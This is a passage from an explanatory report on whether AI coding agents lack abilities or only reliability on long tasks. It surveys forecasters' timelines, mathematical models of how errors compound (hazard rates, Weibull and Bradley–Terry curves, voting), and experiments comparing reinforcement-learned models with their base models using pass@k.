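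Whether agents need something new here depends on how well skills carry over between kinds of work. Lifland thought they would carry over fairly well, because an agent that can finish a very large project must already have handled many parts of it without clear feedback. But he acknowledged that fast progress on checkable tasks had repeatedly had less practical effect than he and others expected. Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argued that AI companies were paying for special training on skills such as navigating a web browser and building financial models in Excel, which would be pointless if models were about to learn such skills on the job. The training could still be a sensible stopgap, however.

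A reader commenting on that essay at the Dwarkesh Podcast proposed testing whether models trained on a wider range of tasks pick up unfamiliar ones faster, without further training. If they do, and the effect grows with more training, companies may be teaching general judgment by accident. If they don't, the training won't carry over to work that nobody can grade.

### Whether each nine costs as much as the last

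Even if agents lack none of these abilities, the last gains in reliability could take a very long time. On this middle position, each tenfold cut in failures takes as much work as the one before. Gorman, who bases this rule on experience with software that must almost never fail, thinks people underestimate the work left because going from 90% to 99% reliability looks like a small gain, even though it cuts failures tenfold.

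Taken literally, this rule is less discouraging than it sounds. If every nine takes the same amount of work w, then

total work = w × log₁₀(1 / failure rate)

If each tenfold cut in failures takes the same amount of work, an agent that fails once in 10,000 tasks needs only four times as much work as one that fails once in ten. A company that did the same amount of work every year would then cut failures tenfold at regular intervals, and one that did more each year would do so at ever shorter intervals. This is the steady progress expected on the reliability view, though it leaves open how long each interval lasts. The outlook is worse if each tenfold cut takes more work than the last. Gorman suspects something like this, describing perfect reliability as a wall that pushes back harder the closer one gets.

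He also makes an argument about cost that does not depend on the exact rule. For each step an agent takes, he considers the chance C that the model makes no error and the chance P that a check catches an error before it spreads. The step then ends well with probability

R = C + (1 − C) × P

If the model is right 90% of the time, checks that catch 90% of its errors bring R to 99%. To reach 99.9%, the checks have to catch 99% of the errors. Checks that good are expensive, and Gorman thinks that beyond some point they will cost more than a company gains by letting agents work alone for longer. He expects the cheapest arrangement to keep a person involved. If he is right, full automation could be possible but not worth paying for. But his estimate depends on prices, which could change a lot if agents become good at checking one another.

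Karpathy compares software with self-driving cars because both driving and software involve many rare situations that a product's makers did not prepare for. He told Patel that these keep turning up long after a good demonstration, and that engineers have to deal with them one by one. He also thinks that failures in serious software can do enough harm to demand the same care as driving.

In other ways, software is easier to automate than driving. An agent can usually undo a change to software, unlike a turn in a car, and a company can test the change before any customer sees it. Developers can run a program thousands of times in conditions close to real use, while a simulated road only approximates a real one. The required reliability may also be lower. Gorman writes that very few development teams have ever achieved 99.9% reliability per step, so an agent would not need to reach it to match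 most teams. The comparison with driving therefore works best for software that handles money, medical equipment or private data, where some mistakes are permanent, and less well for an internal tool that a company can repair the next morning.

Nobody can yet check the claim about nines directly, because benchmarks are too small and contain too many mistakes. The METR researcher estimates that measuring performance at 99% would take about 300 very different tasks for each range of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% were impossible to pass, even a perfect agent would score only 98%, and its measured time horizon at 99% would be zero. The researcher adds that halving the number of times a person has to intervene may not halve the person's work, because the remaining failures are likely to be more complicated. This would slow automation even if each nine were easy to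 reach.

### How forecasters turn the gaps into dates

To forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", Lifland and Jurkovic estimated how long agents would take to gain the abilities they lack. A superhuman coder is an AI system that can do all the coding of an AI company's best engineer, much faster and more cheaply. In their "benchmarks and gaps" method, they first predicted when agents would match roughly the best human scores on RE-Bench. They then listed what such agents would still be unable to do, as a series of milestones that each include all the earlier ones. For each milestone, they estimated how many months it would take at the 2024 pace of progress. A simulation adds up the months and adjusts for changes in pace, including the help that AI gives to AI research.

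| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long projects with clear instructions and tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague goals and no tests provided | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Lower cost and higher speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

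*Median estimates, in months of progress at the 2024 pace.*

The forecasters disagreed most about how long it would take agents to learn to work from vague goals without tests. FutureSearch's estimate was three times Lifland's and six times Jurkovic's, partly because its forecasters thought agents would need memory to handle the unclear and changing wishes of dozens of people. Lifland's own range for this gap ran from less than a month to almost four years. None of the estimates rests on much data, and Lifland and Jurkovic say most of them are much less rigorous than those for task length and cost.

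The method accounts for the abilities that sceptics name, but it assumes that ordinary progress will supply each one after some number of months. Learning on the job has no row of its own. The list could also be incomplete, since people have often discovered what a benchmark left out only after models did well on it. The last row is meant to cover such omissions, but its size is a guess. The forecasters' definition of a superhuman coder also doesn't require it to come up with experiments or set priorities, so one could exist while people still decide what to build. In a discussion of a critique by the blogger titotal, one reader worried that the forecast might describe a coder that is reliable only when feedback is clear. Another participant replied that the forecast includes messy, open-ended engineering, and that the gaps exist to account for it.

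The same group, now the AI Futures Project, later built a different model, the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the AI 2027 models had. Its milestone is the "Automated Coder", which the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This is weaker than full automation, because a company could prefer the AI and still have people steer it.

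The model's date for the first Automated Coder depends heavily on whether each doubling of the time horizon is assumed to be easier or harder to achieve than the last. The METR researcher reports that changing this assumption can put the date anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

A simplified calculation with numbers from the 2025 paper shows why. Suppose the first doubling takes 4.5 months. If every later one also takes 4.5 months, the horizon doubles ten times in 45 months and becomes about a thousand times as long. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the total time for infinitely many doublings is

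4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

so the horizon becomes infinite in the same period. If each takes 10% more time, there are only about seven doublings, and the horizon grows roughly 150-fold.

The two views support different values in the model. Later doublings in the length of project an agent can do should get easier if an agent that can do a one-month project already has nearly everything it needs for a two-month project, but harder if longer projects keep requiring new abilities, such as learning on the job. The model can't be used to decide between these views, because the person running it chooses the value.

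The group has since tried to rely less on time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other ways of estimating the date, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other, which they prefer, on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up the coding of engineers at AI companies. In the simplest version, Kokotajlo put uplift at 2 in August 2026, assumed that the part above 1 would double every five months, and took an uplift of 20 to mean an Automated Coder. That part has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings and gives May 2028. All three methods gave similar dates. The overall medians were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland, whose 90th percentile was October 2070.

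In their latest forecast, from November 10, Lifland and colleagues expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. They used several methods, whose central dates run from February 2027 to mid-2028. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Several of the methods extend a recent trend, and one of those trends is in "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments. The forecasters therefore assume that judgment will keep improving along with everything else. Someone who thinks agents' judgment will stop improving on hard-to-check work would reject that assumption, and the agreement between methods would not persuade them, because most of the methods share it.

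### Poor error recovery fits both views

The distinction between missing abilities and poor reliability is open to objection. An agent that builds on a mistake it failed to notice is bad at recovering from errors. This can be called a missing ability, since good engineers notice such mistakes. It is also a cause of unreliability, since the agent succeeds whenever it happens not to make the mistake. In Gorman's terms, raising P (the share of errors that checks catch) is a gain in ability that appears in the results as a higher R.

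The reliability requirement in Lifland and Jurkovic's 2025 forecast depended on an assumption about ability. They guessed that an agent that succeeds on 40% of tasks within human cost and speed would reach only about 45–50% if it could take ten times as long, because it would mostly fail to use the extra time to find its mistakes. If a superhuman coder had the same weakness, they thought it might need a success rate of more than 90% on the benchmark. They settled on 80% because they expected a real superhuman coder to be much better at planning and at correcting its mistakes.

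Whether an agent seems to lack an ability or only reliability also depends on the size of the task. Suppose a project has 100 steps, and an agent gets each one right 90% of the time but never repairs an error. On any single step it looks capable but slightly unreliable. It completes the whole project about once in 38,000 attempts, so anyone who tests it on whole projects will conclude that it can't do them. Both descriptions are correct, and improving the agent's performance on single steps would eventually let it complete whole projects reliably.

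The two views still differ despite this objection. Some mistakes produce a failing test or an error message, and companies' existing training can teach agents to respond to these. Others produce no such signal, like the "corrected" rounding rule in the billing code. The reliability view is right about error recovery if more of the same training also helps agents catch a larger share of the mistakes that produce no signal. If agents get better only at catching mistakes that produce a signal, they lack something that this training does not supply.

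## Mathematical models of how errors add up over long tasks

### Independent steps

The simplest model treats a long task as a chain of steps. An agent gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and a single mistake ruins the whole task. The chance of completing n steps is then

S = p^n

Setting S to one half gives the number of steps at which the agent succeeds half the time:

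n = ln(0.5) / ln(p) ≈ 0.69 / (1 − p)

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. At 99.9% per step, it has the same chance on a task of 693 steps, and at 99.99%, about 6,900. Going from 99% to 99.9% looks like a trivial gain on a test of single steps, but it lets the agent complete tasks ten times as long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) concludes that benchmarks of short tasks can make progress seem to slow down while the length of task that models can complete keeps growing exponentially. This supports the view that agents only need to become more reliable, if real work follows the formula.

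The researchers tested language models on a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt assigns a number to each of 100 common words. In each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its attempts. The models were also nearly perfect when the researchers tested lookup and addition separately. They made mistakes when they had to do both and keep track of the total. Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns than smaller ones, although the smaller ones could already do a single step.

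Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, so the assumption of a constant p was false. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. With a fully correct record, most models still did somewhat worse at turn 100 than at the start, apparently because of the longer prompt, but very large ones stayed nearly perfect. With more wrong answers in the record, accuracy at turn 100 dropped further, even in the very large models. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. A language model learns to continue a text in the most likely way, which may mean adding another mistake when the text is already full of them.

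Self-conditioning disappeared in the Qwen3 models that reason before they answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning taught these models to aim for success instead of a likely continuation, or that removing the earlier reasoning from the prompt helped. Either way, a weakness that did not shrink with model size went away with a kind of training that companies already use. This supports the reliability view, but the evidence comes only from a task in which each step has one right answer. On a version of the task that gave all the words at once, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% success, while Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432.

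The formula also assumes that an agent never repairs a mistake. If it repairs a share r of its mistakes before they do damage, the number of steps at which it succeeds half the time becomes

n ≈ 0.69 / ((1 − p) × (1 − r))

An agent that repairs 90% of its mistakes can therefore complete tasks ten times as long as one that repairs none. *ReflectPO* (2026) found that a small model, Qwen3-8B, later recovered from about 19% of its erroneous steps on two benchmarks of multi-step tool use. That rate would let it complete tasks only 1.2 times as long as if it repaired none. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), Wang, Wen and colleagues used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on the contradiction. The sample contains only failures,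 so it doesn't show how often agents repair their mistakes in runs that succeed.

### A constant hazard rate

Real tasks don't divide neatly into equal steps, so Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, measured them by the time they take a skilled person. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), he proposed that each agent has a roughly constant hazard rate. The hazard rate is the chance of a fatal error in the next stretch of a task, given that none has happened yet.

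The formula follows in a few lines. Let S(t) be the chance that the agent gets through a task of length t, and let λ be the hazard rate. In each tiny stretch of time, the agent loses the same fraction of its remaining chance of success, so

dS/dt = −λS, which gives S(t) = e^(−λt)

If h is the 50% horizon, then e^(−λh) = 1/2 and λ = ln(2)/h. Substituting this gives

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, with h as the half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Solving for the length at which the agent succeeds with probability q gives

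t = h × log₂(1/q)

With the 27-hour horizon that METR reported in November 2026, this comes to about 8.7 hours at 80% success and 23.5 minutes at 99%.

Ord found that this curve fitted METR's early results about as well as METR's own curve, with one parameter instead of two. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it implies an 80% horizon 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon. METR had measured 0.25, a difference within the margin of error. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the whole task, and that agents are bad at recovering from earlier mistakes.

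A constant hazard rate did not fit human performance. METR's human testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant hazard rate, they would succeed only about 0.4% of the time on 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. People may be better than AI agents at correcting their mistakes, or the higher success rate may come from combining results from people of different skill.

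### A hazard rate that falls during the task

In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's results with a Weibull curve, which engineers and doctors use when the risk of failure changes over time. Written in terms of the 50% horizon, the curve is

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

When k is 1, this is Ord's formula. When k is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on, so an agent that has completed the early part is less likely to fail in the next hour. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every language model and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones. For people, it was about 0.37. Better models had a lower hazard overall, but k was not clearly related to model size.

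Ord accepted the result within two weeks. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he wrote that agents probably do not have a constant hazard rate, and put the typical k at about 0.6. Compared with a constant hazard rate, a k of 0.6 raises the predicted success rate on tasks longer than the 50% horizon and lowers it on shorter ones, because more of the risk comes at the start. On a task of 108 hours, four times the 27-hour horizon, an agent with a constant hazard rate succeeds 6% of the time and one with k = 0.6 succeeds 20% of the time.

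| Success rate | Longest task, constant hazard | Longest task, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 99% | 23.5 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
| 99.9% | 2.3 minutes | 1.8 seconds |

*Calculated from a 50% horizon of 27 hours.*

The values in the bottom rows come from the formula, and nobody has measured them. For METR's human testers, with k = 0.37 and a 50% horizon of an hour and a half, the formula gives a 99% horizon of less than a tenth of a second. People can plainly do some longer tasks with 99% success, so the curve can't be right that far from the 50% point. Hamilton also found that the Weibull curve fitted no better overall than METR's, as each curve fitted seven models better. Ord points out that the two curves' 99% horizons differ by a factor of 20 and calls horizons at that level "deeply uncertain".

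The value of k also may not describe how the hazard changes within a task. Suppose an agent works on equal numbers of easy and hard tasks. Each hour, it has a 5% chance of failing on an easy task and a 50% chance on a hard one, however long it has been working. Overall, 27.5% of tasks fail in the first hour. Of those that survive five hours, only about 7% fail in the sixth, because almost all the hard ones have already failed. A curve fitted to all the tasks would show a falling hazard, although the hazard is constant within each task.

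Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a curve of success against task length can't rule it out, however much data goes into the curve. The same curve is compatible even with a hazard that rises during each task.

Running each task more than once helps show whether the hazard changes during a task. If the hazard is constant, succeeding twice at a two-hour task is as hard as succeeding once at a four-hour task of the same kind. If the hazard falls, succeeding twice at the short task is harder, because the agent goes through the risky early part twice. Zhao applied this comparison to METR's public records and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model, but found signs of a rising one for several of the strongest models. When Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed with real people, the signs of a rising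 hazard disappeared in the newer of METR's two data releases but remained for three of the five strongest models in the older one.

Even this method assumes that the opening steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps in a short one. Zhao tested this with chains of arithmetic. Qwen3-8B got all 24 steps of a 24-step task right in 697 of 800 runs, but got the same steps right in only 573 of 800 runs when they began a 48-step task. gpt-oss-20b did 31.5 percentage points worse on its first 48 steps when the task had 96. The largest part of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. An apparent rise in the hazard could therefore mean that longer tasks are harder from the start.

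Whether the hazard falls matters for how companies should use agents. If it did, with k = 0.6, splitting a 27-hour task into 27 one-hour pieces for fresh agents would cut the chance of success from 50% to 7.5%, because every agent would start in the risky phase. In Zhao's experiment, however, a fresh start helped. When Qwen3-8B was given the correct halfway value and did the second half as a new task, its error rate returned to about that of a short task. But the experiment used small models doing arithmetic, and software projects might behave differently.

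### From success rates to dates

Converting these curves into dates requires assuming that horizons will keep doubling every 3.6 months and that the shape of the curve will stay the same. The goal here is 99% success on 40-hour tasks, about a working week. With a constant hazard, the 99% horizon has to grow about 100-fold, from 23.5 minutes to 40 hours. That takes 6.7 doublings, or 24 months from November 2026, so agents would reach the goal in late 2028. With k = 0.6, the horizon has to grow about 1,700-fold, from 1.4 minutes. That takes 10.7 doublings, or 39 months, so agents would reach the goal in early 2030.

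Agents would meet a lower standard much sooner, succeeding at 80% of 40-hour tasks after about 8 months with a constant hazard and 12 months with k = 0.6. Beyond 99%, each further nine of reliability (99.9%, then 99.99%) would take another 12 months with a constant hazard and 20 months with k = 0.6. A nine every 20 months matches the fast end of the pace Karpathy described at Tesla.

These dates are fragile, mainly because they depend on extending the trend very far. With a constant hazard, agents that reached the goal would have a 50% horizon of about 2,800 hours, well over a working year. With k = 0.6, it would be about 46,000 hours, or 23 working years. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the task set it used before November. If the doubling time returned to the seven months Ord used in 2025, the estimates of 24 and 39 months would become 47 and 75.

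The shape of the curve is just as uncertain. Raising k from 0.6 to 0.9, the top of Hamilton's range for the best models, shortens the 39 months to about 26. Hamilton estimated k from older models and tasks, and training that made agents better at repairing mistakes could change k. More data of the same kind would do little to resolve the uncertainty, since Hamilton thinks it would take more than 10,000 tasks to distinguish the curves at failure rates around one in 10,000.

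Requiring 99% success from an unattended agent on a week's work may be too strict, since a company's own staff may not be that reliable. METR's human testers fell far short of 99% success on long tasks, although they lacked the background knowledge and colleagues that engineers usually have.

### Length as a measure of difficulty

In all of these calculations, a long task is harder than a short one because it offers more chances to fail. Jacob Hilton proposed another explanation in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*. A long task has more parts, so it is more likely to contain a very hard one. An agent may fail because it can't do the hardest part, rather than because it was unlucky at some step.

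Hilton turned this into a formula with a simple game. A task draws a number of random values in proportion to its length, and an agent draws a number of values in proportion to its ability. The agent succeeds if the highest value of all is one of its own. Every value is equally likely to be the highest, so if the agent draws a values and the task draws b, the chance of success is a/(a + b). When a equals b, this chance is one half, so in terms of the 50% horizon the formula becomes

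S(t) = 1 / (1 + t/h)

The Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians use to rate chess players, has the same form. The curve in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) does too, but METR estimates the steepness separately for each language model, while Hilton's argument fixes it at 1. METR's estimates for 14 models ranged from 0.71 to 1.13. Most were a little below 1, as expected if the measured task lengths contain some error.

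For a 27-hour horizon, Hilton's formula gives a 99% horizon of about 16 minutes and predicts 99% success on 40-hour tasks in 26 months. These figures are close to those from the constant-hazard formula, so forecasts from the two formulas will rarely show which is right. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted both kinds of curve to models' results on Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming problems, and found similar horizons and nearly the same ranking of models.

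If agents fail through bad luck, like agent B in the earlier example, retrying and better checking will make long projects possible with the skills they already have. If they fail because one part is too hard, like agent A, retrying will achieve little. Dividing the project among several agents won't help either, because one of them will still get the hard part.

METR's records contain some evidence for the difficulty explanation. METR typically has each model attempt a task eight times. Zhao reports that, in a statistical study Fithian co-wrote, a model's attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. If the attempts had been independent, the figure would have been about 60%. Much of the variation is therefore between tasks rather than between attempts at the same task. However, some of the tasks that a model always fails may be broken, and some that it always completes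 may just be easy.

Hilton's explanation doesn't show that agents need new capabilities. In the game, an agent that draws twice as many values has a horizon twice as long, and ordinary training could supply more of them. Agents would need new capabilities only if ordinary training could never teach them some parts of the work, which would limit the horizon. If agents could never do one subtask in 1,000, and engineering tasks drew their subtasks at random, the 50% horizon would stop growing at about 693 subtasks, even if agents did everything else perfectly. METR's trend shows no such limit so far, but it is based mostly on tasks that a program can check.

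Both explanations are probably partly right. Hilton noted that the constant-hazard model leaves out agents' ability to recover from small errors, while the difficulty model leaves out that they sometimes fail at parts easier than the hardest one. In a reply, Ord suggested combining the two, so that the agent must pass every one of a series of challenges of varying difficulty. He called his own constant-hazard model a first approximation and expected a better one to replace it.

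### How voting and checking stop errors adding up

An agent with a high error rate per step can still complete a very long task if something catches its errors as they occur. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A language model that got 99.9% of moves right would have essentially no chance of making them all without a mistake.

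The researchers gave each move to a separate call to a model, which received only the strategy, the current position and the previous move. They repeated the call until one answer was k votes ahead of every other, then passed the resulting position to the next call. If the right answer has probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

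At 99.9% accuracy, each extra vote in the required lead makes a wrong result about 1,000 times less likely. A lead of two votes gives about a 35% chance of completing all the moves correctly, and a lead of three gives 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task would need only a few more votes per step. With a lead of three, the system solved the puzzle without error using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason before it answers.

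Voting works only if the right answer is more common than any wrong one and the calls don't keep making the same mistake. The researchers found that long or badly formatted answers often contained shared errors, so they discarded them and asked again. Even then, one move took 18 rounds of voting. In Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, majority voting helped only slightly. One likely reason is that each call in that task received the whole record, including any earlier mistakes, while each call in the Hanoi experiment received only one position, which was almost always correct.

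Each call also has to be limited to a small part of the task. If a call had to make 100 moves at 99% accuracy per move, only 37% of its answers would be entirely correct. At 1,000 moves, fewer than one in 20,000 would be. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost of reaching a given reliability rises exponentially with the number of steps in each call. Their method is harder to apply to software because its voting counts only identical answers as agreement, and two good programs for the same job rarely match word for word. The prompt also supplied the strategy for the puzzle, whereas an engineer has to work out the steps. The researchers tried letting agents vote on how to divide up a problem, and the early results were promising, but they tested this only on multiplying large numbers.

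For most software, tests are more practical than votes. Suppose a project has 1,000 steps, an agent gets each right 99% of the time, and a perfect test can check the finished work. The agent would need about 23,000 attempts at the whole project on average. If a perfect test also checked every 10 steps and the agent redid only the blocks that failed, it would finish after about 1,100 steps, 10% more than the minimum. But if that test missed one in ten faulty blocks, the chance of a correct final result would be 35%.

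To redo a block, an agent has to return to the state before the mistake. In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system that saves the agent's prompt together with its working files, so that the agent can return to an earlier point with information about what went wrong. Without this information, the agent may repeat its mistake. The system raised success rates on long engineering assignments across several models. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56 of them, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again.

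## Training experiments: new abilities or steadier use of old ones

On the reliability view, the training that companies already use will keep raising agents' success rates until failures are rare. That can happen on every kind of work if the training teaches models to do tasks they could never do before. If it only makes them succeed more often at tasks they could already do occasionally, the gains will stop once they do those tasks every time. Researchers have compared models before and after training to test which is true.

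### How reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks works

Training starts from a base model, which here means the model before reinforcement learning. The developer gives it a task that a program can check, such as fixing a bug so that hidden tests pass. The model makes several attempts, often 8 or 16. The program runs the tests on each attempt and gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The training software then adjusts the model's weights to make the text of successful attempts more likely and the text of failed ones less likely. This repeats over thousands of tasks.

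A common version of the method, called GRPO, compares each attempt with the others at the same task:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of eight attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58, which set the direction and size of the adjustment. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the task. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) calculates that when a model solves a task 5% of the time, it learns nothing from 66% of groups of eight attempts.

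Developers therefore often leave out tasks that the model never solves. *SWE-Universe* (2026), which trained coding agents, first ran the base model on each task and removed those that were too hard or too easy.

Training with a simple pass-or-fail reward can raise a model's success rate on a task from one in ten to nine in ten, but it can't directly teach a task the model always fails. It could still do so indirectly, if what the model learns from other tasks helps it with that one.

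### Comparing models over many attempts

Researchers usually compare pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, before and after training. If training only makes the model more reliable on tasks it could already solve, the trained model will do better with one attempt, but the base model will catch up as k grows. If training adds abilities, the trained model should stay ahead at any k.

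Suppose a base model solves one problem on 10% of its attempts and another on 1%. Training raises the first figure to 90% but lowers the second to zero. On a single attempt, the average success rate rises from 5.5% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model solves 96% of the problems on average and the trained model only 50%.

To estimate pass@k, researchers run a larger number of attempts, n, and count the successes, c. The standard estimate is

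pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no success. For example, if 2 of 10 attempts succeed, there are 252 ways to choose five attempts, and 56 of them leave out both successes. The estimate of pass@5 is therefore 1 − 56/252, or 78%. Putting the observed 20% success rate into the simpler formula 1 − (1 − p)^k would give 67%, and that method comes out too low on average.

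### Base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ran this test on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. Most of their models came from the Qwen2.5 family and had 7 to 32 billion parameters (weights). The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts per problem.

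In one of their training runs, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 450 steps on 2,000 mathematics problems. Its success rate on a single attempt at those problems rose from 9.9% to 42.5%, but the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 67.2% to 64.3%. On similar problems that the researchers had kept out of the training, that share fell further, from 69.1% to 63.9%.

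The coding results followed the same pattern. Yue and colleagues took a model trained on 12,000 programming problems and tested it on LiveCodeBench, a collection of short programming problems. Of problems 400 to 450, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20. The trained model failed four of the problems the base model had solved and solved one new one. DeepCoder, a stronger model with 14 billion parameters, showed a similar trend.

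The researchers suggest that the training keeps the model close to its base model because almost any text that departs far from what the base model would write is nonsense and earns no reward. Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's solutions, did let a model solve problems that its base model could not. But it requires a stronger model, so it can't be how the best models acquire new abilities.

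If the same holds for coding agents, this kind of training can raise reliability only up to a ceiling, which is the share of tasks the base model can sometimes do. In the mathematics run, the ceiling was roughly 67%. Training covered more than half the distance to it, but the other third of the problems would stay out of reach however long training continued. Agents would not necessarily need a breakthrough, because companies keep making better base models, and each could raise the ceiling. The reliability view would then depend on pretraining, which the Redwood researcher thought was improving agents' judgment relatively slowly.

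### Longer and broader training

In 2025, NVIDIA researchers trained a small model with reinforcement learning for much longer, in a project called ProRL. They argued that reinforcement learning can extend what a model can do, especially in fields where the base model had little practice. NVIDIA's report *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes the method. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and trained on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. To stop it from settling too early on a few approaches, the researchers penalized it for drifting from a reference copy of itself and periodically replaced that copy with a newer one. Its single-attempt success rate rose by 13.9 percentage points on coding and 54.8 on logic puzzles.

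*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), by a team that included several of the ProRL researchers, then compared the ProRL models with their base model over as many as 16,384 attempts per problem. On three kinds of puzzle, the trained model stayed ahead at the largest number of attempts tested, which supports ProRL's claim. But over all 3,404 questions in the main comparison, a later version of the trained model solved 48 that the base model never solved and failed 175 that the base model solved. On one set of 323 LiveCodeBench problems, the first version gained 10 and lost 21.

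Some of the most impressive gains were gains in reliability. On hard graph-coloring puzzles, the base model was right 12% of the time with one attempt and the trained model was right 96% of the time, but both solved every puzzle within 2,048 attempts. Wu and colleagues also found that the base model sometimes gave a correct answer in a format that the checking program rejected, so they made the program more lenient before comparing the models. Otherwise, a model that had only learned the right format could have appeared to have a new ability.

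The losses were smaller in larger models. A model with 14 billion parameters gained the ability to answer 16 questions and lost the ability to answer 23. Small model size may therefore explain part of the shrinkage, though no model tested gained more than it lost overall.

ProRL's progress stopped after about 3,000 training steps. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) got the same model improving again by raising the number of attempts at each problem from 16 to 512. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has a 3% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts and a 64% chance in 512. They conclude that some apparent limits of reinforcement learning come from how researchers have set it up. Higher scores alone don't show that the model gained a new ability, but the experiment does show that a model can learn from very rare successes.

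### Agents that work in many steps

In most of these experiments, the model wrote one answer and received no feedback until it had finished. Yue and colleagues suggested that training models to work in many steps, with feedback after each, might teach them more.

In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on a small agent that searches for information. Some questions required two searches, the second depending on the result of the first, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. With 64 attempts per question, the trained agent solved 81 of 100 such questions and the base agent solved 77. The trained agent did slightly worse than the base agent with only one attempt, so the gain was not in reliability.

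The trained agent gained five questions and lost one, which is too few to prove much. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would happen about 22% of the time. Zhai and colleagues explain the result as a shift towards strategies that the base agent already used occasionally. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) also reports that the trained model stayed ahead of its base model as the number of attempts grew.

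In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test on software engineering. They trained a 30-billion-parameter coding agent on 230 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports and feature requests, and tested it on the other 270. They first trained the agent to imitate selected records of earlier attempts, then used reinforcement learning that also rewarded it for writing tests that catch wrong fixes.

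| | 1 attempt | 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 31.9% | 46.7% |
| After imitation | 35.2% | 51.1% |
| After reinforcement learning | 43.0% | 60.7% |

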